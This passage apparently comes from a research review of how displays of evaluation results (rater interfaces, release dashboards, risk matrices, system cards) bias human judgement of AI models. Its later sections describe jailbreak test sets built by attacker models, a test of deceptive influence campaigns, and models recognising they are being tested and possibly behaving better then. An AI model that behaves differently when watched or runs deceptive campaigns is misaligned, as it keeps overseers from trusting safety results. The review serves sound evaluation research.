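In a single case, this reasoning can be sound. Suppose someone starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer, and a search would find a contradiction 40% of the time if the answer were wrong and 5% of the time if it were right. Finding nothing should make them about 83% sure, and finding a contradiction should lower their confidence to about 27%. Across many wrong answers, their average confidence should fall to about 60%, because some of the searches would find contradictions. But the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose. They seem to have given too much weight to finding nothing, or to material that supported some part of the AI's answer.

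These questions were deliberately far outside the participants' expertise, unlike much of what company raters judge. The results apply best to raters checking work they couldn't have done themselves, which is increasingly common as models improve.

### Suggested labels that inflate a model's score

What raters see on their screens can also affect people who never see those screens, because the ratings become the data behind other people's dashboards. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how large this effect can be in an experiment with 410 annotators.

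In the main part of the experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York City about health and Covid vaccination. They chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and could give an excerpt several labels or none. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. The others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, shown as a list headed "Suggested tags", as a list that named AI as the source, or as answer options that were already highlighted.

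A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions, depending on the display. Naming AI as the source apparently made little difference. Highlighting had its clearest effect on unanimous choices. All five annotators chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when the software highlighted them, compared with 8% when the annotators saw no suggestions.

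The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't see them.

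Schroeder and colleagues then used the annotators' labels to grade GPT-4 with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model assigns most of the labels people chose and few that they didn't. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average against the labels from unaided annotators. It scored 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions as a plain list, although its own labels hadn't changed. When the researchers repeated the procedure with suggestions from Meta's Llama model, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

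Conclusions about the conversations changed too. Unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while those who had seen GPT-4's list applied it to 19. A health department that relied on the second set of labels would have a quite different idea of why people got vaccinated.

It's hard to say which labels were better, because many excerpts had several defensible interpretations. Annotators had 20 labels to keep in mind, and GPT-4's list may have helped them notice ones they had overlooked. But even if every change was an improvement, the assisted labels can't serve as an independent test of GPT-4, because its suggestions influenced them.

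A release reviewer would have trouble noticing the problem without asking what the annotators saw on their screens. The dashboard would show a score of 0.79 from human labels, and the agreement among annotators would look reassuring because they had all seen the same suggestions.

### The effort of disagreeing

Rating software often makes it easier to agree than to disagree. A rater might accept an AI's suggestion with one click but have to type a correction to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 participants, far more than any other experiment in this group.

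Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure above it that supposedly came from an AI. They had to decide whether each figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

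The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Someone who accepted all seven would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%.

The extra effort of entering a correction made participants reject fewer suggestions. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for participants who didn't have to enter a correction, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues took other factors into account.

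As with a release decision, whether that matters depends on which mistake is worse. If missing a dangerous reply is worse than flagging a harmless one, a company that looked only at average accuracy could wrongly conclude that the correction box did no damage.

Beck and colleagues also changed the order of the suggestions. The first three were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. This had no meaningful effect on how people treated the remaining seven, although ideas about first impressions and anchoring suggest that a bad start would make people more suspicious. Perhaps participants judged each table afresh, or already had firm opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference either.

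Participants with more favorable views of AI missed more of the errors and were less accurate. Their views came from a survey on AI and automation that 1,230 of the participants had completed a week before the task. This is a correlation, but it held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The result is uncomfortable for AI companies because their staff probably think better of AI than the average person does.

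The kind of error mattered far more than the design of the task. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but just 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Since everyone saw suggestions, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

### A score beside each choice

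The displays so far mostly showed verdicts or labels rather than numbers such as win rates or deltas. The closest experiment with numbers used a simple computer game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's choices between its outputs.

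Participants first learned the rules by playing. In a simple version of the game, players lose one point per move, gain one point per coin, and gain 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Participants then answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of clips. A control group of 42 people saw only the clips. Another 39 people saw each clip with its partial return, and 43 saw each clip with its regret. Nobody told participants to use these scores.

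Partial return and regret can favor different clips. Suppose two clips each start five moves from the goal and last three moves. In clip A, the vehicle drives away from the goal and picks up a coin. In clip B, it heads straight for the goal.

- The partial return is the total number of points earned during the clip. Clip A has −2, from three moves and a coin, and clip B has −3, so A looks better.
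- Regret is the number of points that the vehicle's decisions cost it compared with perfect play. Perfect play from the start earns 45 points, from five moves and the goal. After clip B, the vehicle can still earn 45 in total, so its regret is 0. After clip A, it is eight moves from the goal and can earn at most 40 in total, so its regret is 5, and B looks better.

Participants' choices moved toward whichever score they saw, partial return or regret. In both groups, choices were easier to predict from the score shown than the control group's choices were, and both differences were significant (p < 0.01).

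Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this influence useful, which makes sense for their purpose. An algorithm that learns from people's choices relies on an assumption about how people choose. If the assumption is that they add up the points within a clip, but someone prefers clip B because the driving was sensible, the algorithm may get that person's values wrong. Getting people to choose in the assumed way should reduce such errors without changing what they want. In the experiment, AIs that learned from the influenced choices were usually more likely to play nearly perfectly than AIs that learned from the control group's choices.

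The scores on the screen were correct, however, because the researchers had invented the game and knew its rules. Companies have no equivalent formula for what makes a chatbot's reply good, which is why they ask raters. If raters saw a score from an imperfect formula, their choices might move toward it in the same way, and their ratings would then be less useful for discovering that the formula was wrong. The experiment didn't test incorrect scores, so it can't show how readily people would reject one.

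Changing only the question had a weaker effect. In groups of nine people, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices significantly toward partial return. Asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question intended to shift people toward one way of choosing significantly shifted them toward a different one. These results are tentative because the groups were so small, but they suggest that designers can't reliably predict a question's effect from its wording.

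None of these experiments showed people an earlier score for the output they were judging. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed earlier scores to AI judges instead. Eight older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, graded 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below the passing mark of 4.

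Seven of the eight AI judges gave lower grades when the prompt included an old score, a revision note and an attempt number than when they saw only the text. In the worst case, the average grade fell by 0.7 points and the share of passing grades fell by 22 percentage points. Telling the judge to disregard the extra information didn't reduce the effect. Because the score appeared alongside the note and attempt number, it may not explain all of the drop. This isn't direct evidence about people, but AI judges now produce many of the win rates that people read, so an old score in a judge's prompt could distort a dashboard before anyone sees it.

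### Applying the results to win rates and deltas

The finding by Schroeder and colleagues applies most directly to win rates, because it doesn't depend on the dashboard reader's psychology. If raters see which answer an AI judge chose before they choose their own, the win rate partly measures the judge's choices. If the company then checks the judge against those raters, the judge will look more accurate than it is. Both problems also affect deltas, unless the judge influences ratings of the candidate and the incumbent equally.

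Displaying a running win rate could bias raters similarly. Suppose a candidate model has a true win rate of 54%, and one comparison in ten is a toss-up that raters normally split evenly between the models. If raters who saw a banner reading "candidate leading" gave every toss-up to the candidate, its win rate would rise to 59%. Nobody in these experiments saw such a banner, so the size of the effect is a guess. The results on suggested labels make a shift toward the leading model plausible, particularly in comparisons without a clear right answer.

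Whether release reviewers see a verdict or a metric depends on how the designer presents the number. "54%" and "+0.3 points" are metrics, but a green "passed" badge or a label such as "safety regression" is a verdict on the question the reviewer is supposed to consider. By analogy with the fact-checking experiment, a badge with a persuasive written rationale should help when the evaluation is sound and do the most harm when it isn't. A delta shown on its own is more like the scores in the driving game. Reviewers may adopt it as their standard without being asked to, even though a win rate measures model quality much less exactly than those scores measured driving.

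The dashboard equivalent of an evidence-only display would show a set of the model's actual replies without totals or badges. Someone or something would have to choose the replies. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI chose the quotations, and this worked reasonably well even where its verdict was wrong. A selection of replies could be much less balanced, for example if software picked the model's most impressive answers.

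Release reviewers also know far more about their work than a new recruit on a rating platform. The later fact-checking round suggests that more skilled people gain less from an AI's help and that its verdicts can do more harm to their judgments. But this applies only to reviewers who can form their own opinion. A reviewer who has read none of the model's replies and has no other results to compare with the dashboard is more like the freelancers who were researching surgery and Lojban, and may accept the displayed verdict because they have seen nothing that contradicts it.

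## Experiments on managers, clinicians and risk assessors who read summary scores

A rater usually judges one or two outputs at a time, but a release reviewer has to combine many results, some good and some bad, into one recommendation. Managers do something similar when they evaluate a company division, as do doctors when they weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms and officials when they rank risks. Researchers have run experiments on all three tasks, though the participants were often business students instead of managers and members of the public instead of risk officials.

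### Measures that only one division has

Many companies evaluate their divisions with a balanced scorecard, a table of performance measures in four categories (finance, customers, internal processes, and learning and growth). Kaplan and Norton introduced it in 1992, and by the end of 2000 about 40% of the Fortune 1000 had adopted it, according to an estimate in Gagne, Hollister and Tully's *Using the Balanced Scorecard* (2006). Some measures, such as sales growth, are common to every division, while others, such as the share of catalog orders filled with errors, are unique to one division and meant to reflect its strategy.

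Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, tested whether evaluators use the unique measures. According to a summary by Taylor (2004), the participants were 58 MBA students. Each student rated the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. Each division's scorecard had 16 measures, eight common to both divisions and eight unique to that division, each with a target and an actual result. Lipe and Salterio varied how far the results exceeded the targets on the common measures and on the unique measures.

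Only the common measures affected the ratings. Accounting researchers call this the common-measures bias, and it also occurs outside business. Slovic and MacPhillamy had found in 1974 that people give less weight to information they have about only one of two options.

The closest parallel in AI is a new behavioral test run on the candidate model but not the incumbent. Suppose a company writes such a test for flattery. The dashboard then shows both models' win rates and harmful-response rates, but only the candidate's flattery score. If reviewers behave like the students, that score will have little influence on their recommendation, even though the company presumably wrote the test because it was worried about flattery. Testers' impressions have the same disadvantage, and OpenAI gave them less weight than the metrics when it released the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

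Difficulty in interpreting the numbers doesn't fully explain why Lipe and Salterio's students ignored half of the scorecard. A score can be hard to interpret with nothing to compare it with, as Hsee's students found with the distortion of CD players. But Lipe and Salterio gave their students a target for every measure, so the students could see how well one division had done without looking at the other.

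AI companies can also usually turn a unique measure into a common one by running the new test, such as the flattery test, on the incumbent model. Clothing companies lack this remedy because they can't count catalog errors in a division that has no catalog. The remedy doesn't work when the candidate can do something the incumbent can't, such as operate a computer, and those new abilities may be where reviewers most need to pay attention.

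### Small differences and missed targets

Gagne and colleagues suspected that Lipe and Salterio's students had ignored the unique measures because the differences were small. Results averaged about 10.6% above target in the "high" condition and were still about 6.5% above target in the "low" condition. Gagne and colleagues reused the materials but set results either 20% above or 20% below target. They analyzed ratings from 38 MBA and accounting students on a 100-point scale.

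| Average rating | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target |
|---|---|---|
| Common measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Common measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 |

Ratings were 13.5 points higher on average when the unique measures were above target (p = 0.004), so these students did not ignore them. Good common measures raised ratings by 8.7 points (p = 0.056). These results don't show that unique measures mattered more, because that comparison depends on two groups of about ten students each, with average ratings of 75.0 and 70.2. A five-point gap between groups that small could easily be chance.

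The experiment changed the size of the differences and introduced missed targets at the same time, so it can't show which change made the students pay attention. The students had also practiced building a scorecard beforehand. The two divisions each student saw were always equally far from their targets, so there was little to learn from comparing them. Release reviewers spend much of their time comparing a candidate with an incumbent, which may encourage the common-measures bias.

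Even so, the result is some evidence that reviewers would notice a dramatic failure on a new test. A mild deterioration is a greater worry, especially if nobody has decided what score would be unacceptable. Setting a limit for the flattery test before running it would help reviewers notice if the candidate failed to meet that limit.

Designers sometimes replace results with plus and minus signs, or with green and red signs. If the signs marked results as above or below target, both of Lipe and Salterio's conditions would show only pluses, and readers couldn't tell them apart. In Gagne and colleagues' experiment, the signs would show the direction of each result but not its size. The invented candidate's harmful-response rate would get a plus when compared with the release limit and a minus when compared with the incumbent's rate.

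Grouping the measures can also change a reviewer's impression. Suppose a candidate gets a plus on each of six capability tests and a minus on each of two safety tests. A reviewer who counts signs finds six pluses and two minuses. If the designer groups the tests under "capability" and "safety" and gives each heading one sign, the same reviewer finds one plus and one minus. Neither count reflects how serious the safety failures are.

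### Justification, assurance and explanation

Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in another paper called *The balanced scorecard*, tested two remedies for the common-measures bias: requiring managers to justify their evaluations to a superior, and providing an assurance report, in which an independent third party vouches for the quality of the scorecard's measures. Either one increased the use of unique measures.

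The two remedies probably work differently. Requiring managers to justify their evaluations presumably makes them examine the scorecard more carefully, since it gives them no new information about the measures. An assurance report does add information about whether the measures are reliable. If evaluators had ignored unfamiliar measures partly because they doubted them, they would have good reason to use them more after an outsider had checked them. An AI company could ask reviewers to explain in writing how each new test affected their recommendation, or ask an outside evaluator to check whether the flattery test measures flattery.

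Relying more on a measure doesn't always improve decisions. If the flattery test is badly designed, a conscientious reviewer who gives it full weight may make a worse recommendation than one who ignores it. This is a reason to prefer assurance, because an honest assurance report on a bad test should lead reviewers to give the test less weight.

Explaining why a measure is on the scorecard also helps. *The Balanced Scorecard* (Banker, Chang and Pizzini, 2004) confirmed the common-measures bias, but found that evaluators who had information about how measures were linked to a division's strategy relied more on the linked measures than on the common ones. Without that information, they relied more on the common measures. A release dashboard might apply this by including a sentence beside the flattery score explaining that an earlier model flattered users and none of the existing tests caught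 it. *The balanced scorecard* (Kang and Fredin, 2012) overcame the bias with a more general prompt, giving evaluators feedback on the importance of using all the measures.

People who are held accountable may choose evidence to suit whoever they answer to, though. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability can lead them to emphasize the information their colleagues and superiors find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. In an advertising agency, for example, research staff are likely to favor numbers, and creative staff empathy and personal judgment. By analogy, a release reviewer who answers to the head of product might defend a recommendation with win rates, while one who answers to a safety committee might concentrate on harmful responses. A company that wants the justification requirement to draw attention to neglected tests should therefore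 consider who will read the justification.

Release reviewers also discuss results with colleagues, while the students in the clothing-company experiments rated alone. One reviewer who understands the flattery test could point it out to the others. But the group could also spend most of its time on the win rate, because everyone knows how to talk about it.

### Treating a measure as the goal

Reviewers can weight every measure sensibly and still lose sight of the goals the measures represent. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) describes this as surrogation, in which managers act as though a measure were the goal itself. A manager who wants satisfied customers, for instance, may start to care only about satisfaction survey scores, without intending to cheat.

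On a release dashboard, the harmful-response rate on 2,000 test prompts stands in for the harm a model will do when millions of people use it. Suppose developers train a candidate model on prompts that resemble the test, and its harmful-response rate falls from 0.8% to 0.4% on the test but stays at 0.8% on prompts unlike those it was trained on. A reviewer who has come to treat the test result as the model's actual safety will conclude that the model is twice as safe.

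*Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which surrogation was less common among managers whose pay depended on several measures of the same goal. Several measures might also help people who review releases. If the dashboard showed the rate on new prompts next to the rate on the usual test, the gap between 0.8% and 0.4% would remind them that neither number is the same thing as safety. But the experiments concerned pay, and a reviewer's pay may not depend on a safety score. The result probably applies more directly to the teams that build models, if their employers reward them for improving a particular metric.

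In the 2013 paper, managers who had helped select the strategy were less prone to surrogation. A company could involve its reviewers in deciding what counts as harmful behavior before anyone chooses a test for it, so that they know what the test leaves out. Reviewers have less reason to think about those omissions if they first see "harmful-response rate" as a column heading.

### Relative and absolute changes in risk

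Medical researchers have studied whether to report a change in risk as a proportion or as a difference, a choice that also arises with every safety delta. Akl, Oxman and colleagues pooled 35 studies, with 83 comparisons between formats, in Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011). The review's example is an osteoporosis drug that lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%. The table shows it next to the invented AI candidate.

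| Format | Osteoporosis drug | AI candidate compared with incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 50% fewer fractures | 60% more harmful responses |
| Absolute change | 5 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| Number needed for one extra case | 20 patients treated to prevent one fracture | About 333 prompts for one more harmful response |
| Frequencies | 100 in 1,000 falls to 50 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 rises to 8 in 1,000 |

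People found a treatment more persuasive when they saw the relative reduction than when they saw the absolute one, by an average of 0.66 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81). If the responses followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the relative figure would be more persuaded than one who saw the absolute figure about 68% of the time. People also perceived the relative reduction as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, though the confidence interval for this difference extends almost to zero.

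Average understanding was practically the same for the two formats. This would fit the idea that a display can change a judgment without causing a misreading, but the interval for understanding is wide (−0.39 to 0.43), so the studies could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

People thought an effect was much smaller when they saw it as a number needed to treat than when they saw it as an absolute reduction, yet they were about equally persuaded by both formats. Kale and colleagues found a similar gap between people's estimates and their decisions.

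Akl and colleagues found no differences overall between health professionals and consumers. Medical training apparently gives little protection, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI expertise to give more. Release reviewers who see the same safety test every month have an advantage, because they will know roughly the underlying rates. The review included no studies of policy makers, whose job is perhaps the closest to a release reviewer's. None of its comparisons measured actual behavior, so a difference in persuasion may overstate the difference in real prescriptions.

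Some of the preference for relative figures is also reasonable. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, a plan for a study of medical reviews, cites research in which clinicians were more inclined to prescribe a drug that halves the risk of death than one that lowers it from 2% to 1%. The effect is the same, but the relative figure alone, like "60% worse", leaves out the starting risk, which could have been much higher than 2%.

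The difference between the formats matters most when the starting risk is small. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, reports that relative reductions then seem larger than absolute ones. Harmful-response rates are often below 1%, so "60% worse" is likely to alarm reviewers far more than "0.3 points worse". This prediction is a small extrapolation, because the Cochrane review covers treatments that reduce a risk and the candidate increases one.

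Mixing formats in one report could be worse than choosing the wrong one. The candidate won 540 comparisons and lost 460, so its developers could truthfully report the benefit in relative terms, as 17% more wins than losses, and the harm in absolute terms, as only 0.3 points worse. Akl and colleagues make a similar argument against reporting relative values alone, which they say don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

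The usual advice in medicine is to report both relative and absolute measures. CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, recommends this, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a randomized trial on decisions about cholesterol drugs, cites an earlier review in which people judged effects more accurately when they saw the rates with and without treatment. A dashboard could therefore report "8 in 1,000, up from 5 in 1,000" and add the relative change afterward.

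The guide for designers of decision aids reports that people perceive less risk when they see the baseline first and then the increase. "5 in 1,000, plus 3 more" may be less alarming than separate rates of 5 in 1,000 and 8 in 1,000, and nobody has shown which reaction is correct. Using the same format for every release would at least stop the report's writer from choosing whichever version suits the result.

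### Risk matrices

When a risk is too uncertain for a precise rate, governments and companies often place it on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The UK's National Risk Register has used five levels of likelihood, each about five times as likely as the one below. The 2017 version labelled the axes from 1 to 5, which makes the steps look equal.

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested alternative matrix designs in two randomized experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. The second experiment compared labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. All participants learned that each level was five times as great as the one before, then answered 18 questions about hypothetical floods, such as which of two risks had fallen more.

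People with the multiplying labels got 10.4 questions right on average, compared with 7.6 for people with the ordinary labels. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could read those answers off the multiplying labels. The group with the multiplying labels still did better when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out.

With the ordinary labels, moving a risk from level 5 to level 4 looks the same as moving one from level 3 to level 2. On the multiplying scale, the first move is a drop from 625 to 125 and the second is a drop from 25 to 5, so the first reduction is 25 times as large. The ordinary labels also distort scores calculated by multiplying likelihood by impact. A risk at level 3 on both axes scores 9, while one at level 5 for likelihood and level 1 for impact scores 5. With the multiplying labels, both score 625.

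An AI company that graded failures from 1 to 5 for frequency and severity could mislead its reviewers in the same way. If each frequency level meant a tenfold increase, a failure that moved from level 2 to level 3 would be ten times as common, but the dashboard would show an increase of 1. The company could easily guard against this by printing the rates next to the levels.

Sutherland and colleagues also tried making the cells larger toward the high-risk corner. The Winton Centre at Cambridge, which ran the experiments, reports in its leaflet *Which risk should I fix?* that people scored 7 out of 18 with a conventional matrix and 11 out of 18 with one that combined the new labels and the larger cells. Nearly all of that improvement seems to come from the labels, because with multiplying labels and the explanations printed on the axes, people averaged 10.9 with ordinary cells and 11.1 with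 enlarged ones.

In the first experiment, the ordinary matrix had no statistically significant advantage over a short paragraph of text. But each matrix showed only one or two risks, and a matrix should be more useful for comparing twenty.

It's less clear how much experienced reviewers would gain from new labels. People who said they were used to risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard design, so Sutherland and colleagues suggest some training before an organization changes a familiar format. But experts can still struggle with logarithmic scales, on which equal steps represent equal multiples. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

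### Colored cells and release limits

Sutherland and colleagues didn't vary the colors that usually fill a risk matrix, but they called for experiments on them, and members of the same group later ran some. In *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?*, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) looked for a boundary-crossing effect, in which people prefer an option that moves a risk from one color to another even when a different option would reduce the risk more.

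The researchers found some evidence for the effect, but it was inconsistent across risks with different levels of impact, and they call the results preliminary. The Winton Centre is less cautious in its leaflet, which describes people's decisions as "biased towards moving risks from one colour of cell to another" and highly numerate people as the most likely to show the bias. If that holds up, reviewers at AI companies may be especially prone to it, because they are probably much more numerate than the public.

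The color may matter less than where the designer puts the boundary. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a 2026 review of experiments on color, found mixed results for the popular idea that seeing red impairs performance. In one large group of these results, 28 of 50 showed no effect. Replacing red with orange on a dashboard without moving the boundary therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

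Suppose a dashboard cell turns red when one kind of failure occurs in more than 1% of responses, and a company has time for only one fix before release. It can reduce bad medical advice from 1.1% to 0.9%, which turns its cell green, or reduce equally serious bad legal advice from 3% to 2%, which leaves its cell red. In a million responses with the same mix of questions as the test, the medical fix would prevent 2,000 failures and the legal fix 10,000. A reviewer drawn to the color change would choose the medical fix.

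That choice would be a mistake if someone had picked the 1% boundary only to make the chart easier to read, but it could be sensible if the company had good reason to think failures became much more dangerous above 1%. Proto and colleagues similarly suggest that designers consider removing color when they want to inform people without bias, but see a use for it when a matrix communicates a standard for action. A release dashboard often has to do both, so a designer could reserve color for limits that block a release and leave the other results uncolored.

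## What evaluation displays show in practice

AI companies usually publish a system card or model card when they release a model. This report of test results can run to more than 200 pages. These cards are probably the best public evidence of what release reviewers look at, although reviewers may see other internal displays. A card shows which wording, comparisons and margins of error the company chose, but not whether its design influenced anyone.

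### Harmless responses with and without instructions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company offers with two levels of safeguards. One table gives the "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests in seven languages that the model answered without facilitating the harm. Anthropic tested the model on its own and on claude.ai, where it also gets standing safety instructions. The last two columns below restate three of that table's rows as failures.

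| Model | Harmless, on its own | Harmless, claude.ai | Failures, on its own | Failures, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Anthropic describes the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the first column as almost two percentage points. In relative terms, Fable 5.1 failed 46% more often than Opus 5 when the models were tested on their own, but 68% less often on claude.ai. On claude.ai, it also nearly tied with Fable 5, the model it replaces. A reviewer could therefore see a regression, a large improvement or no change, depending on the column and the comparison model.

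The percentages don't show what the failures were like. According to Anthropic, most of the gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to name an injection dose, then gave details of how to inject more safely. The company deliberately graded strictly, and many of the responses it counted as failures discouraged drug use. A reviewer would need to read some of those responses to decide how much the 1.67 points matter.

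Anthropic reports overcaution as a failure rate instead of a success rate. The next table gives the "refusal rate" on harmless requests, where lower is better, and Fable 5.1 scored 0% on its own. The child safety results alternate between harmless response rates and refusal rates across four columns, so higher is better in the first and third columns and lower is better in the second and fourth. The captions explain this clearly. But if attribute framing affects reviewers as it affects shoppers, they will be more comfortable with one harmful response per thousand, shown as 99.9% harmless, than with one unnecessary refusal per thousand, shown as 0.1% refused.

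### Margins, bold type and perfect scores

Anthropic prints margins of error for the results on harmful requests, child safety and self-harm, but not in the seven tables on agent safety, which cover models that use tools and computers. Most of these seven tables show the best score in bold, and six captions include a warning that the bolding does not account for the margin of error.

In a test of malicious coding requests, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 share the best refusal rate, 90.7%, and Mythos 5.1 has 90.3%. Each model answered 61 prompts ten times, so the difference is two or three responses out of 610. Reviewers who only look for bold type will see that Mythos 5.1 scored lower, but not how small the difference is.

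Tables that print margins of error for other scores omit them for perfect scores. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm at claude.ai, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 94% of the time, plus or minus 7 points, while Fable 5 scored 100%. A 7-point margin would fit a test of about 50 conversations with three failures. A model that really failed 6% of the time would still get a perfect score on about one such test in 22. Without a margin, the 100% looks like the most certain figure in the column, but the test was too small to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

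OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals in its table on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. For tests that combine images and text, OpenAI writes that the model generally did better than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline on hateful content was not statistically significant.

### Comparisons that favor the newer model

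OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having attacker models try to break earlier GPT models. The company says it therefore expects those earlier models to score lower on the set.

This effect could be strong. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on a random 10% of jailbreak prompts. If a tester collects only the prompts that worked on the older model, that model will score 0% on the collection and the newer one about 90%. In practice, a prompt that works on one model often works on another, so the newer model's actual advantage should be smaller. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training Astra. This tests whether Astra learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on, but the older models are still at a disadvantage if that attacker targeted them too.

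In a separate post on Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests used prompts chosen in the same way, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts, which reviewers couldn't tell from the two percentages alone.

Anthropic handled a similar problem by leaving some models out of its results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from successful attacks in public red-teaming competitions. Models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because competitors tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic shows only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer but removes some older models that a reader might want to see.

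An earlier model's score can also change from one card to the next. Both companies warn of this, because the tests or the models may have changed since the earlier figures were published. OpenAI also retired two older tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Someone who compares a new score with one from last year's card may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

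Some comparisons give only a relative change. In the overview of its card, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The overview doesn't give the number of flags for either model.

### Results that mix two models

A row's label can also be misleading. When Anthropic's safety filters detect a possible cyberattack, they pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In one test of coding agents, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1. The row labeled "Claude Fable 5.1" shows that 9.26% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.68% for Opus 5, but no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

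Anthropic counts the older model's answers because customers would receive them, which makes sense for a decision about the product. But the row is nearly useless for judging whether Fable 5.1 itself is easy to attack. The 369 direct answers are more relevant, though they may not be typical, because the filters had not flagged those requests. Anthropic explains this below the table, so a dashboard that copied only the table would omit the explanation.

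### Thresholds, cut-offs and axes

Anthropic's policy on harmful manipulation has a threshold called Tier 2, for a model that can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. The company tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on two simulated campaigns. The model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2.

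Anthropic nevertheless classifies the result as "inconclusive" because the model scored near the top of the scale, where the test distinguishes ability levels poorly, and because another AI simulated its targets. Both points are reasonable. But reviewers who saw only the word "inconclusive" wouldn't know that the score had reached the range, and a red cell alone would leave out the company's reasons for doubting the test. The results table has neither a threshold nor a verdict, so readers have to find both in the text.

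For its broadest test of misaligned behavior, Anthropic had one AI investigate each model about 4,100 times and another score the transcripts on dozens of traits. The axes on many of the charts end well below the maximum score of 10. Every transcript gets a score on nearly every trait, including traits that have nothing to do with the scenario, so the averages are hard to interpret on their own. Anthropic recommends using the averages mainly to compare models.

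Plotting an average score on a full ten-point axis could hide important changes. Suppose 1% of transcripts score 9 for some dangerous behavior and the rest score 1. The average is 1.08. If the dangerous share doubles, the average rises only to 1.16, which would be barely visible on that axis.

Reporting the share of transcripts above a cut-off avoids the problem with averages. Anthropic did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in the card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of that model's test transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or more means that signals inside the model linked its awareness of the test to something it did.

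cheema found it unclear how common the awareness was, and objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behavior. A reviewer needs to know the direction. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, every safety score in the card is too favorable. This is one reader's criticism, but it documents something that experiments with a right answer can miss, namely a reader who understands the number and still can't tell what to conclude from it.

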